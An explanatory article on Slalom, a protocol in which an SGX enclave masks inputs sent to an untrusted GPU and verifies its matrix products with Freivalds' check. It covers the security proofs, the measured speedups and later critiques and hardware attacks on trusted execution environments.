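# Slalom: verifiable and private neural network inference with a trusted enclave and an untrusted GPU

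## What problem does Slalom address?

Slalom is a protocol for running a neural network on a computer whose owner the user does not trust. It divides the work between a slow, protected area of the main processor, which the user trusts, and a fast but untrusted graphics processor (GPU). The GPU does most of the arithmetic. The protected area disguises the user's data before sending it to the GPU and checks the GPU's answers with a randomized test that takes little computation. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh, then at Stanford University, posted *Slalom* in June 2018. They presented it that year at a privacy workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, with results for two image-recognition networks, VGG16 and MobileNet. The version they presented at another conference, ICLR, in May 2019 adds ResNets, a family of deeper networks.

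### What the client wants from the server

A client has data and wants the output of a neural network that runs on a server. *Gazelle* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that has trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in retinal images and wants to sell access to it. If the hospital distributes the network, it can no longer sell access, and the network may reveal details about the patients whose images it was trained on. If the hospital keeps the network on its own server, customers have to send in their medical images, which the hospital may not want because a data breach would leave it liable.

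A client who receives only a label also cannot tell whether it is right. Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) point out in *SafetyNets* that a cloud provider can save money by secretly running a smaller, less accurate network than the one the client asked for. Malware on the server could do worse, such as letting certain people past a face-recognition login.

Tramèr and Boneh turn these worries into definitions. Write F for the network, x for the client's input and F(x) for the correct output.

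A scheme has t-integrity if the client accepts a wrong answer with probability less than t, whatever the input and however the server misbehaves. The client may also abort, so the definition doesn't prevent a server from refusing to give a usable answer. An answer counts as correct if it matches the output of the network F, so if F mistakes a 4 for a 9, the correct answer is 9.

Input privacy means that the server learns nothing about the client's input x. Formally, the server's views when processing any two inputs must be computationally indistinguishable, so that no feasible computation could tell which input the client sent.

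Keeping the model F private from the server means that the server learns nothing about F beyond something like its approximate size. Keeping it private from the client means that the client learns no more about F than the answer F(x) reveals. If the model is hidden from clients, a server could use a different one for each client without anyone knowing. Tramèr and Boneh therefore say that the server should first commit to one model, and then convince the client that this model produced the answer.

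### What an enclave offers

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that runs code isolated from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The isolated program and its memory are together called an enclave. Tramèr and Boneh worked with Intel's version, SGX, which keeps the enclave's memory encrypted and decrypts it only as data enters the processor. Even someone with full control of the server would get only ciphertext by copying that memory.

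A remote client still has to check that the enclave exists and is running the right program. It does this through remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which code the enclave is running and the client checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

That already gives a complete solution. The client checks the attestation, opens an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave, and sends x through it. The enclave computes F(x) and returns the answer through the same channel. The host (everything in the server outside the enclave, including the GPU) handles only encrypted traffic. This scheme provides integrity, input privacy and both directions of model privacy, and Tramèr and Boneh use it as the baseline to improve on.

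The client does have to trust the chip, because Slalom's security guarantee assumes that the enclave is sound. Ghodsi and colleagues object to trusted hardware because the client must rely on the manufacturer and assume that nobody can tamper with the device, and can't easily verify either. The objection had some force in 2018. SGX explicitly does not defend against side channels, which are clues such as memory-access patterns that other programs on the same machine can observe. Researchers had also just shown that Spectre-type attacks, which exploit the way processors run instructions ahead of time, worked against SGX. Tramèr and Boneh reply that a standard neural network performs the same operations whatever its input, so access patterns reveal little. That seems right for the networks they study. For Spectre, they could only point to fixes Intel was preparing and to other designs such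 as Sanctum, an academic enclave architecture.

### Why the enclave was slow

The SGX processors of 2018 had 128 MB of protected memory. VGG16's 138 million weights (the numbers a network learns in training) take up about 550 MB. An enclave that needs more than the protected memory has to page, moving encrypted blocks out to ordinary memory and back, which is very slow.

Extra threads did not help much inside SGX either. On the same quad-core processor outside SGX, running several images through a network in parallel gave close to four times the throughput with four threads. Inside SGX, Tramèr and Boneh got no speedup for VGG16 and less than 1.5 times for MobileNet. They suspect that memory was again the cause, since each thread needs its own working space and the total soon exceeds SGX's memory limit. At the time, SGX was also available only on desktop processors, which were weaker than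 server processors.

MobileNet shows the gap most clearly because it was designed for devices with little computing power and its 4.2 million weights fit easily into protected memory. The enclave classified 16 images a second, while an Nvidia TITAN XP, a high-end GPU of the period, classified 900, or 56 times as many, with no security. Adding more SGX processors could narrow the gap but would use more electricity. Although the GPU drew 85 watts to the enclave processor's 30, it was still at least 18 times more energy-efficient per image.

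An enclave alone could probably process more than sixteen images a second. Hynes's talk slides, *Privacy Preserving ML*, list 32.4 images a second for MobileNet in a rival system that uses only an enclave, and 35.7 for Slalom with its GPU. The table is labeled CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images than the ImageNet photographs Tramèr and Boneh used, so the numbers may not be comparable. Still, part of the 56-fold gap may be due to the particular enclave software, and any speedup would look smaller against a better-tuned baseline.

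### Where the work in a network lies

A neural network alternates between linear layers, which multiply their input by fixed weights, and non-linear activation functions, which usually act on each number separately. One kind of linear layer, the fully connected layer, computes Wv + b, where v is the input vector, W the weight matrix and b a vector of constants. Another, the convolutional layer, slides small filters across an image and adds up the products at each position, which is equivalent to a matrix product with a special structure. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

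A neural network's linear layers require far more computation than its non-linear steps. A fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs nearly 17 million multiplications, while the ReLU after it needs 4,096 comparisons. Tramèr and Boneh found that the non-linear steps made up about 1.5% of the computation for VGG16 on a single processor thread.

Slalom depends on this imbalance. Linear layers take nearly all the time, and they are also easy to check with Freivalds' check (a randomized test of a matrix product) and to disguise with random masks. Non-linear steps are hard to hand over safely, but they take so little time that the enclave can keep them. If the enclave had only that 1.5% to do, it could run VGG16 about 67 times faster than it can alone. Checking and masking use up much of this gain, and the measured speedups are between 4 and 20 times.

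### The cryptographic alternatives

Two earlier systems work without trusted hardware. One of them, Gazelle, protects the client's input and, like Slalom, handles the network's linear layers separately from its non-linear steps. For the linear layers it uses homomorphic encryption, which lets the server compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For the non-linear steps it uses garbled circuits, which let two parties jointly evaluate a function without showing each other their inputs. Gazelle assumes that both parties follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from it, so its guarantee does not cover a server that cheats on the computation. The client does not see the weights, though it learns the number of layers and the size of each.

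SafetyNets provides integrity but not privacy. The server supports its answer with an interactive proof, in which it replies to random challenges that a wrong answer would almost certainly fail. The client and server both know the model. The proof works only for networks built from additions and multiplications, so the activation function has to be something like squaring, and ReLU can be used only in the final layer.

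The table follows Tramèr and Boneh's 2018 comparison. Throughput, the number of inputs processed per second, is relative to that of the enclave alone.

| Approach | Integrity | Input privacy | Model hidden from server | Model hidden from client | Relative throughput (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNets | yes | no | no | no | at most 1/200 |
| Gazelle | no | yes, with advance preparation | no | yes, apart from some architecture | at most 1/1,000 |
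| Enclave alone | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| GPU alone | no | no | no | yes | at least 50 |
| Slalom | yes | yes, with advance preparation | no | yes | 4 to 20 |

The two cryptographic entries were measured on small networks. The largest network SafetyNets tested, a four-layer speech model, processed about 13 inputs a second, compared with more than 3,500 in the enclave. Gazelle took 3.5 seconds and 300 MB of traffic to classify one image with an eight-layer network that the enclave ran 450 times a second. These comparisons are rough. The SafetyNets figure comes from a notebook processor, and SafetyNets reports that the proof adds under 5% to the server's work, so a fair part of that gap may come from the hardware and software rather than the proof. Neither system requires the client to trust a chip manufacturer, but the gaps are so wide that anyone who does accept the enclave has little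 reason to choose either system for speed.

### Why the host must know the model

Slalom does not keep the model's weights secret from the host, as running the whole network inside the enclave would. The GPU belongs to the host and needs the weights in readable form to multiply by them. The masks that hide the client's input from the host do not hide the weights.

Letting the host see the weights is not a problem when the model is public or when the host owns it, as with a company that sells predictions from its own network through a web service. The weights can stay hidden from the company's customers, because the enclave sends them only the answer. In the hospital example, Slalom suits a hospital that runs its network on its own server, but not one that rents a GPU from a cloud company it distrusts, since that company could copy the network. For the same reason, Slalom does not suit a client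 who uploads a private model to somebody else's machine, or a developer who wants to install a secret model on customers' hardware. Later researchers tried to hide the weights as well, with mixed results, but in 2018 the way to do it was to keep the whole computation in the enclave and accept the slower speed.

### Two processors in one machine

In most research on outsourced computation, the party checking the work is remote, so it is important to limit communication. Slalom's enclave and GPU share a machine and exchange data at every linear layer, which adds up to more than 50 MB per image for VGG16. Sending that much over a 100-megabit-per-second internet connection would take about four seconds per image, plus a round-trip delay for each layer, but it is tolerable inside one server. SafetyNets needs less than 8 KB for its proof, though on much smaller neural networks. Protocols that reduce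 traffic tend to add computation for the party doing the work, whereas Slalom accepts more traffic to keep the GPU's computation low.

Slalom takes this arrangement from work on chip manufacturing. *Verifiable ASICs* (Wahby, Howald and colleagues, 2016) addresses the problem of a government or company that needs a custom chip (an ASIC) but does not trust any of the few factories able to make an advanced one. It proposes pairing a fast chip from an untrusted factory, which computes the result and a proof, with a slow chip from a trusted but outdated factory, which checks the proof. Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether checking took the checker less work than doing the computation itself. *Verifiable ASICs* sets a harder test, in which the two chips together must use fewer resources than the trusted chip working alone. Slalom must pass much the same test, since the GPU and the enclave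 checking its work must together outperform an enclave that does everything.

Their own system passed it only narrowly. It needed large computations made up naturally of additions and multiplications, and an untrusted chip more than a decade ahead of the trusted one. Tramèr and Boneh put the gap at over two decades, perhaps because the earlier system's main evaluation pairs a 350-nanometre trusted chip with a 7-nanometre untrusted one, and those manufacturing generations are that far apart. With either gap as the requirement, a general-purpose proof had too much overhead for an enclave and a GPU of roughly the same age. Tramèr and Boneh instead used a check that works only for linear operations, which make up nearly all of a neural network's computation.

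Both designs also depend on work done in advance. Wahby and colleagues prepare data for the trusted chip and keep it, encrypted, on a hard drive. A 10-terabyte drive holds enough for a day at 10,000 runs a second. Slalom's enclave likewise stores encrypted values outside its memory for inputs that have not yet arrived. Wahby, Ji and colleagues later pointed out in *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (2017) that the cost calculations for verifiable ASICs ignored this preparation. Slalom's main reported speedups for private inference also leave it out.

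## How does Slalom check and hide the GPU's work?

The enclave works through the network one linear layer at a time. It adds a random vector, called a mask, to the layer's input and sends the sum to the GPU. The GPU multiplies the sum by the layer's weights and returns the product. The enclave removes the effect of the mask by subtracting a correction it prepared earlier, then checks the result. If the check fails, the enclave aborts; otherwise, it applies the activation function and starts on the next layer. In networks that branch, such as ResNets, the enclave does the same along each branch and adds the results itself.

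### Rounding to integers

Slalom rounds the network's numbers to integers, a step called quantization, and computes modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which a processor rounds after each operation, so an honest GPU's answer could differ slightly from the exact one and fail the check. Furthermore, a mask hides a number completely only if every possible mask is equally likely, which is possible for integers modulo p but not for real numbers. Later systems tried floating-point versions despite these problems.

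Slalom quantizes a number by multiplying it by 2^8, or 256, and rounding. An input of 1.25 becomes 320, and a weight of 0.3 becomes 77. Their product, 24,640, contains the factor of 256 twice, so the enclave divides by 256 after the layer and rounds again. The result is 96, which stands for 96/256, or 0.375.

The prime has to be larger than any value the network produces, or large values would wrap around to small ones. Intel processors handle floating-point numbers faster than integers, and a 32-bit floating-point number can hold every integer exactly up to 2^24, so the prime also has to stay below that limit. Tramèr and Boneh chose 2^24 − 3.

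Rounding reduces accuracy slightly. On ImageNet, the share of images for which the network's top prediction was correct fell from 71.0% to 70.6% for VGG16, from 70.7% to 70.5% for MobileNet and from 76.9% to 76.4% for a 50-layer ResNet. The integrity guarantee assures a client that the rounded network, rather than the original, produced the answer.

### Hiding the input

Write a layer's input x as a row of numbers, so that the layer computes xW. (Adding the layer's constants is cheap, and the formulas here leave them out.) In the offline phase, before any input arrives, the enclave picks a mask r as long as x, with each entry equally likely to be any integer from 0 to p − 1. It also computes the correction u = rW. In the online phase it sends x + r to the GPU, which returns

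(x + r)W = xW + rW = xW + u.

Subtracting u leaves xW. Since r is uniformly random, x + r is too, whatever x is, and the GPU sees only noise.

The enclave does as much work to compute rW as it would to compute xW, so masking moves work into the offline phase without reducing it. Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Slalom at the Carnival* that the two phases together take longer than running the whole network in the enclave.

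The enclave produces the masks with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands a short secret seed into a long sequence that no feasible computation can distinguish from true randomness. It can therefore store the seed instead of the masks and regenerate the mask when an input arrives. Regenerating the corrections would take more computation, so the enclave encrypts them and keeps them in ordinary memory or on disk. The encryption also lets it detect any changes the host makes to them.

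The enclave has to remove the mask before each activation function. ReLU(−3) + ReLU(5) is 5, but ReLU(−3 + 5) is 2, so the enclave can't recover ReLU(x) from ReLU(x + r) by subtracting a value computed in advance from r. *Privacy-Preserving Inference in Machine Learning Services Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2019) states that non-linear operations on noisy data make the results undecodable. Slalom therefore has to mask the input and unmask the output of every linear layer.

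A client who wants only integrity doesn't need the masks. The GPU can then run the whole network without stopping and return the intermediate results for checking at the end. It can also use faster 32-bit arithmetic, whereas masked inputs range up to p, so their products need 64-bit floating-point numbers to stay exact.

The enclave must use each mask only once. If it added the same mask to two inputs, the host could subtract one sum from the other and learn the difference between the inputs. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, show that a less obvious kind of reuse also breaks the privacy protection. In the shortcut they studied, the enclave stores a small set of masks and their corrections, ten in their main experiments, and combines them with fresh random coefficients for each input. This takes much less computation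 than making new corrections, but every mask then lies in the same ten-dimensional space, while the layer's inputs may have more than 14,000 dimensions. An attacker who gets the system to mask a few all-zero inputs sees the bare masks, works out the space they occupy and filters it out of later masked inputs.

Saini and colleagues simulated this attack on TransLinkGuard, a system that uses masks to help keep a model's weights secret. They recovered the secrets of one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 language model in about six minutes, even though they assumed a perfect TEE. Storing more masks slowed the attack but did not prevent it. The attack does not work against Slalom, which draws a new mask every time, but it means Slalom cannot safely reduce the work in its offline phase by reusing stored masks.

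### Checking the answer

The GPU's owner might return a wrong product, and the enclave needs to notice without redoing the multiplication. Rusins Freivalds published a way to do this in 1977. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two n-by-n matrices A and B. The checker picks a random vector s, with each entry drawn from a set S of possible values, and tests whether

Cs = A(Bs).

The check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes 3n² multiplications of numbers, while multiplying A by B in the usual way takes n³. A correct C always passes. By Freivalds' lemma, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/|S|, where |S| is the number of values in S.

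To see why, let D = C − AB. If C is wrong, some row of D has a non-zero entry d, say in column j. The test can pass only if that row multiplied by s gives zero. Once every entry of s except s_j is fixed, this condition becomes d·s_j = c for some fixed c. Modulo a prime, this equation has exactly one solution because d is not zero, so at most one of the |S| equally likely values for s_j satisfies it.

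For a single input, the method at first looks useless. The matrix A shrinks to one row x, and computing Ws takes as many multiplications as computing xW, the job the enclave wanted to avoid. One remedy is to check many inputs together and share the cost of Ws among them, but a large batch does not fit well into SGX's small protected memory. The better remedy uses the fact that the weights stay the same from one input to the next. The enclave picks s once, computes Ws once and stores both. When the GPU's answer arrives and the enclave has removed the mask to get y, it tests whether

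y·s = x·(Ws).

The two sides are equal for a correct answer because (xW)s = x(Ws). The left side takes one multiplication per output number and the right side takes one per input number, for a total of |x| + |y|. A fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs therefore takes 8,192 multiplications to check, compared with nearly 17 million to compute. The same test works for convolutions, which are also linear. A convolution with 3-by-3 filters, 512 input channels and 512 output channels takes 4,608 multiplications per input number to compute and two to check.

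Storing Ws also saves memory, because the enclave no longer needs W. Tramèr and Boneh use the same s for every layer, so the enclave mainly has to store one vector Ws per layer, with as many numbers as that layer's input. For VGG16's linear layers, that is about 9.1 million numbers in total. At four bytes each, they take up 36 MB for one check per layer, compared with 550 MB for the weights. The experiments used two checks per layer, which by the same arithmetic would take about 73 MB, still within SGX's 128 MB.

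Because Slalom fixes s in advance, it must keep s secret. An attacker controlling the GPU who learned s could construct a wrong answer that passes the check. In the original method, the checker can pick s after seeing the answer, so it doesn't matter who learns s later. Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, keep the original order in a related check on data from an untrusted GPU. Their protected hardware freezes the bytes it has received before it generates the random challenge. Slalom can't choose s this late without giving up the stored Ws.

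The enclave can reuse s as long as it stays secret. A correct answer passes for every s, so passing reveals nothing to the GPU about which s the enclave holds. A wrong answer that fails rules out the values of s for which it would have passed, which are at most a 1/|S| share of the possibilities. Over n checks, the chance of a wrong answer getting through therefore grows to at most n/|S|.

Soter and TSQP check the GPU by mixing decoys, which are inputs whose answers the enclave already knows, in with the real data. They build the decoys from a small stored set, and Saini and colleagues found that an attacker can learn to recognize them, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else. Slalom tests every answer instead of using decoys, and the random vector s used in the test never leaves the enclave.

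### A small example

In an example layer with the prime 97, the input is x = (3, 5), and the weight matrix W has the rows (2, 1) and (4, 3).

| Step | Calculation, modulo 97 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave picks a mask in advance | r | (50, 90) |
| Enclave computes the correction in advance | rW | (72, 29) |
| Enclave sends the masked input | x + r | (53, 95) |
| GPU returns the product | (x + r)W | (1, 47) |
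| Enclave subtracts the correction | (1, 47) − (72, 29) | (26, 18) |

The result is right, since 3·2 + 5·4 = 26 and 3·1 + 5·3 = 18. The enclave checks it without that calculation, using s = (7, 11) and the stored vector Ws = (25, 61). The left side of the test is 26·7 + 18·11 = 380, and the right side is 3·25 + 5·61 = 380. Both leave a remainder of 89, so the enclave accepts the result.

If the GPU returns (2, 47) instead, the enclave gets (27, 18) after subtracting the correction. The left side is then 387, which is 96 modulo 97. The right side is still 89, so the enclave aborts. The check would have missed this error only if the first entry of s had been 0, a chance of 1 in 97.

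If the GPU had s, it could return (12, 40), which the enclave would turn into (37, 11). Both numbers are wrong, but the enclave would accept them because 37·7 + 11·11 is also 380.

### The security theorem

Tramèr and Boneh prove both guarantees for a network with n linear layers and k independent checks on each layer. The host cannot learn anything about the input with any feasible amount of computation. The probability that a wrong answer passes, called the soundness error, is at most about n/|S|^k.

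The integrity proof starts from the assumption that all the random numbers are truly random. The enclave computes the activation functions itself, so if it accepts a wrong final answer, the GPU's result for at least one linear layer must have been wrong and still passed the checks. For any one layer, the chance that a wrong result passes all k checks is at most 1/|S|^k. The chance that this happens in at least one of n layers is at most n/|S|^k, because the union bound lets us add the bounds for the separate layers.

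The privacy proof also treats the masks as truly random. Adding a truly random vector that is never reused is a one-time pad, an encryption that hides the message completely. The masked vectors the host receives therefore have the same distribution whichever input the client sent. The host may also see whether the enclave aborts, but that reveals nothing about the input, because if the GPU's answer is off by some vector e, the check passes exactly when e·s = 0, which does not depend on the input x.

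Both arguments must also hold for the pseudorandom numbers that the enclave actually uses. No feasible computation can distinguish these from truly random numbers except with negligible probability, which shrinks faster than one over any power of the security parameter, a measure of the generator's strength. Using pseudorandom numbers instead of truly random ones therefore changes the attacker's chance of success by at most a negligible amount.

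The paper gives the resulting bound as n/|S|^k − negl, but the sign should be a plus. An imperfect generator might help the attacker slightly, so the term has to raise the bound. A minus would mean that pseudorandom numbers are safer than random ones. Xue and colleagues add the corresponding term in their theorem. The error makes no practical difference because the term is tiny.

In the experiments, S is the set of integers from −2^19 to 2^19, which has slightly over a million members. Two checks per layer reduce that layer's soundness error to about 2^−40, or "40 bits" of security. For a network with 50 linear layers, the chance of fooling the enclave is about 1 in 22 billion. A single check with 2^40 possible values would give the same security, but the products would exceed 2^53, above which 64-bit floating-point numbers can't represent every integer exactly. With two checks, products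 stay below about 2^43, and the enclave can add about a thousand of them before it has to reduce modulo p.

### What the guarantees rest on

The theorem assumes an enclave that keeps its secrets, and Tramèr and Boneh do not try to prove that SGX does.

An attacker who can read the enclave's memory can defeat both the privacy and integrity guarantees. A host that learns the masks, or the seed that generates them, can subtract r from x + r to recover the input. If it learns s, it can add any error e for which e·s = 0 without failing the check. Using two check vectors adds little protection, since many errors satisfy both conditions in a layer with thousands of outputs. The host can also unmask traffic it recorded earlier if the enclave still holds the seed, but answers that the enclave checked before s leaked remain sound.

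Most attacks on SGX known in 2018 used side channels, which reveal little about a neural network's input. But Spectre-type attacks had begun that year to let attackers read an enclave's contents directly, which would expose s and the seed.

Physical attacks have since become cheap. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built an interposer from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The device sits on the connection between processor and memory and records the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack works because recent Intel and AMD server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Chuang and colleagues matched repeated ciphertexts to recover a key that Intel's remote attestation depends on, from a machine whose attestation status was fully trusted and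 up to date. They could then use the key to sign attestations for programs running with no protection.

For Slalom, a forged attestation would be worse than a leaked mask. The client would open its encrypted channel to an ordinary program the host controls and send it the input directly, bypassing the masks and checks. Better protection for the attestation keys would not be enough, because Chuang and colleagues also took a private key from an application's enclave. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, describes the method as building a dictionary that translates ciphertext back into data with few possible values. Slalom's long random vectors would probably be harder to read this way, but an attacker who can forge attestations doesn't need to read them.

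The desktop chip in Slalom's experiments belongs to an older line with stronger memory encryption, which changed the ciphertext with every write. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that the older line resisted this class of attack. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that protection to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. The newer server chips therefore ease the memory shortage that slowed Slalom's enclave, but they protect secrets less well against anyone who can open the machine.

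Neither manufacturer treats this as a flaw it must fix. Intel says SGX is still not meant to stop such physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Slalom's client, however, distrusts the machine's owner, who is best placed to install an interposer. Some services now verify that a processor sits in a secure cloud facility, or accept only specific processors known to be in safe places. That helps a client who worries about a service running on rented machines, but the client must then trust whoever runs the building.

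Restricting physical access to a server doesn't stop software attacks, either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracts the secret seed used to derive the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

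## How much faster is Slalom, and what do the figures leave out?

Slalom reports speedups of 4 to 20 times over running the network entirely in the enclave. The highest figures are for checking the GPU's work without hiding the input from it. The figures with input privacy are lower and count only the online phase, which excludes the work done before an input arrives.

### The measured speedups

Tramèr and Boneh classified ImageNet photographs using one enclave thread on an Intel Core i7-6700, a desktop processor, in a machine with 8 GB of memory and a TITAN XP GPU. They wrote their own small neural-network library because frameworks such as TensorFlow rely on operating-system features that an enclave can't use. Outside SGX, the library ran about as fast as TensorFlow on a CPU, so inefficient arithmetic code probably did not slow the baseline much.

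The table gives throughput relative to the enclave alone.

| Network | Integrity | Integrity and input privacy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3 | 10.7 |
| MobileNet | 3.6 | – |
| MobileNet, "fused" variant | 6.4 | 4.1 |
| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | 6.6 to 14.4 | 4.4 to 9.0 |

The paper's abstract reports speedups of 6 to 20 times for integrity and 4 to 11 times with privacy added. The low end of each range comes from the fused MobileNet, a variant that leaves out some of the activation functions. The ordinary MobileNet ran only 3.6 times faster, below the advertised range. Tramèr and Boneh note in their code's documentation that the fused network is untrained, so there is no accuracy figure to go with its speed. They cite other researchers who found that removing these activations improves accuracy. The same documentation lists only VGG16 and the fused MobileNet as working with privacy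 and integrity together, which probably explains the gap in the table.

The private ResNet runs used a preliminary program that performed every operation but lacked properly constructed corrections. Subtracting a wrong number takes as long as subtracting the right one, so the timings are still informative, but they don't show that a private ResNet produced correct answers.

Hiding the input from the GPU adds more time than checking the GPU's answer. If the enclave alone takes 100 units of time to process an image with VGG16, Slalom takes about 5 with integrity only, 8 with privacy only and 9 with both. Masking the data to keep it private makes the enclave read and write more memory at every layer, and it makes the GPU use slower 64-bit arithmetic.

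The GPU was busy for at most 10% of Slalom's running time, and the enclave's work took the rest. Even an infinitely fast GPU would have raised throughput by at most about 11%. On MobileNet, Slalom was 3.6 times as fast as the enclave alone, while the unprotected GPU was 56 times as fast.

### Why large convolutions gain most

Slalom's speedup depends on how much arithmetic a layer does for each number it reads or produces, because the time a check takes depends only on how many of those numbers there are. VGG16 does a lot of arithmetic per number because it has large 3-by-3 convolutions with many channels (the separate grids of numbers that a layer reads and produces).

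MobileNet reduces arithmetic by splitting each convolution into two steps. A depthwise convolution filters every channel separately, and a pointwise convolution then mixes the channels. With 3-by-3 filters, the depthwise step takes nine multiplications per input number. Slalom's two checks take four, so the enclave saves little by handing the step to the GPU. In the fused variant, no activation function separates the two steps, so the enclave can check them together as one linear layer. That cuts the number of linear layers from 28 to 15, and the numbers to check from 10.5 million to 6.7 million.

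The ResNets follow the same pattern. The 18- and 34-layer versions use 3-by-3 convolutions and speed up more than their size would suggest, while the larger ones rely mainly on pointwise convolutions. The deeper ResNets usually gained more because their extra layers are mostly near the end of the network, where there are the most channels. Depth by itself should not change the speedup, since duplicating every layer doubles both the computation and the checking.

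SGX's memory limit could also have inflated the speedups, since it forced the VGG16 baseline to page. Tramèr and Boneh tested this by repeating the experiment on the same processor outside SGX. VGG16 still ran 19.5 times faster with integrity and 8.1 times faster with privacy. MobileNet ran up to 8.9 times faster with integrity and up to 3.9 times faster with privacy. Only MobileNet with integrity alone had a larger speedup outside SGX than inside, although they describe the improvements outside SGX as "even higher". For VGG16, the memory limit explains almost none of the speedup with integrity and perhaps a quarter of the speedup with privacy.

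Tramèr and Boneh estimate that Slalom also saves energy. Average power rises only from 30 watts to 35.5 because Slalom uses the GPU for a small part of the time, and Slalom processes 3.4 to 17.1 times as many images per joule as the enclave alone. The estimate counts the GPU's energy only while Slalom is using it, assuming other jobs can use it the rest of the time. It also leaves out the energy used to prepare masks.

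### The cost of preparing masks

Input privacy requires a lot of computation in advance, because the enclave must compute a new correction for every layer of every image, and each correction takes as much work as the layer itself.

If the enclave alone takes one second to process a VGG16 image, Slalom's online phase takes about 0.09 seconds, but the corrections take about 0.98 seconds, since linear layers make up 98.5% of the computation. The total is about 1.07 seconds, so an enclave with a constant queue of images would finish sooner without the GPU.

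Bruhns and colleagues also object that the GPU sits idle while the slower enclave prepares the masks. They add that the operator has to guess how many inputs will arrive, and if the masks run out, the service must stop and make more.

Storage is another limit. The corrections for one VGG16 image contain 13.6 million numbers, or about 54 MB at four bytes each, so the test machine's 8 GB of memory could hold corrections for fewer than 150 images. A larger supply would have to be read from a fast disk, but the benchmark read its corrections from memory.

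Tramèr and Boneh defend the two-phase design for data that arrives at irregular intervals but needs fast processing. The defence is fair for a service with quiet periods. At 16 images a second, an enclave idle for eight hours overnight could prepare for about 460,000 MobileNet images, although the corrections would fill some 9 terabytes. A service that is busy all day has no idle time for this preparation. Bruhns and colleagues say it is unclear whether Tramèr and Boneh knew of these complications. Tramèr and Boneh's remark about irregular demand suggests that they understood the basic trade-off, but they never measured the offline phase.

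They also could not have measured it with the code they released, which computes the corrections outside the enclave. According to a comment in the code, quoted by Bruhns and colleagues, this is "obviously insecure" and was done for simplicity. Anyone who can see the corrections being computed can also see the masks. In their documentation, Tramèr and Boneh warn against using the program on real data and describe it as a proof of concept for performance tests. It also lacks attestation and the encrypted channel to the client, but they expect these to have a negligible effect on speed. The online timings are probably sound, but the code is not a working private service.

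### Can the GPU prepare the masks?

Bruhns and colleagues propose a remedy called Carnival, which moves most of the preparation to the GPU. For each layer, the GPU generates 453 random vectors and multiplies each by the weights. The vectors and products are public. The enclave then picks a secret random subset of the vectors and adds them up to make a mask. Because the layer is linear, the enclave can get the correction by adding up the matching products. It does no multiplication, and it can reuse one public set for a practically unlimited number of inputs.

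With this method, the enclave would need an average of about 1.9 million additions instead of nearly 17 million multiplications for a fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs. The method would be counterproductive for MobileNet's depthwise layers, where it would require about 453 additions per input number instead of nine multiplications.

Bruhns and colleagues estimate that Carnival speeds up preparation by 2.2 to 11 times. They timed only matrix multiplication, not a complete run, on an Nvidia H100 GPU and in an SGX enclave with 128 threads. The GPU was 1,000 to 5,000 times faster, and they divided that by 453, which in effect compares the GPU's time for 453 corrections with the enclave's time for one. The estimate leaves out the enclave's additions, which would lower the gain, and the reuse of the public set, which would raise it.

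The security argument looks weaker than the speed estimate. It relies on the subset sum problem, in which an attacker sees a total and must work out which items were added to get it. Bruhns and colleagues chose 453 items because the best attack they know of would then take about 2^128 steps. That estimate assumes that each item is a single number modulo a prime of about 453 bits. In Slalom, each item is a vector with thousands of entries modulo a 24-bit prime, and the same subset applies to every entry, so each entry gives an attacker another equation. With at least 453 equations for 453 unknowns, ordinary linear algebra almost always recovers the subset from a mask.

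The host doesn't see the mask, but it can cancel it out of the masked input. Suppose a layer has three inputs and only two public vectors, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 3). Whichever of these the enclave adds to make the mask, the mask's third entry is twice its first plus three times its second. If the input is (3, 5, 4) and the enclave uses both vectors, the GPU receives (4, 6, 9). The host computes 9 − 2·4 − 3·6 = −17. The same calculation on the real input, 4 − 2·3 − 3·5, also gives −17, so the host has learned the exact value of this combination of the input's entries without knowing which vectors the enclave used.

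With 453 vectors and 4,096 inputs, the host could learn at least 3,643 independent facts of this kind. That would usually be enough to tell which of two candidate inputs the client had sent, and Slalom's definition of input privacy requires that the host be unable to do so. VGG16's linear layers average about 570,000 inputs, so the masks would cover an even smaller share of the possibilities.

This objection is an inference from the construction. Bruhns and colleagues do not discuss layers with more than 453 inputs, and no published reply or attack addresses the point directly. The objection resembles the attack by Saini and colleagues on masks built from a small stored set, except that their attacker first had to discover the space the masks occupied, whereas Carnival makes that space public. Using more vectors would not preserve the saving, because removing these exact leaks from the 4,096-input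 layer would take at least 4,096 vectors. Adding up half of them, along with their products, takes as many additions as the original layer takes multiplications.

### Slalom's masks on a language model

More recent TEEs protect far more memory than SGX did in 2018. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) ran two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, with Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine. Their system splits the work as Slalom does but masks the GPU's inputs with floating-point noise. They also adapted Slalom's integer masks for comparison. They left out Slalom's integrity check because they assume the GPU's owner may spy on the data but will compute honestly.

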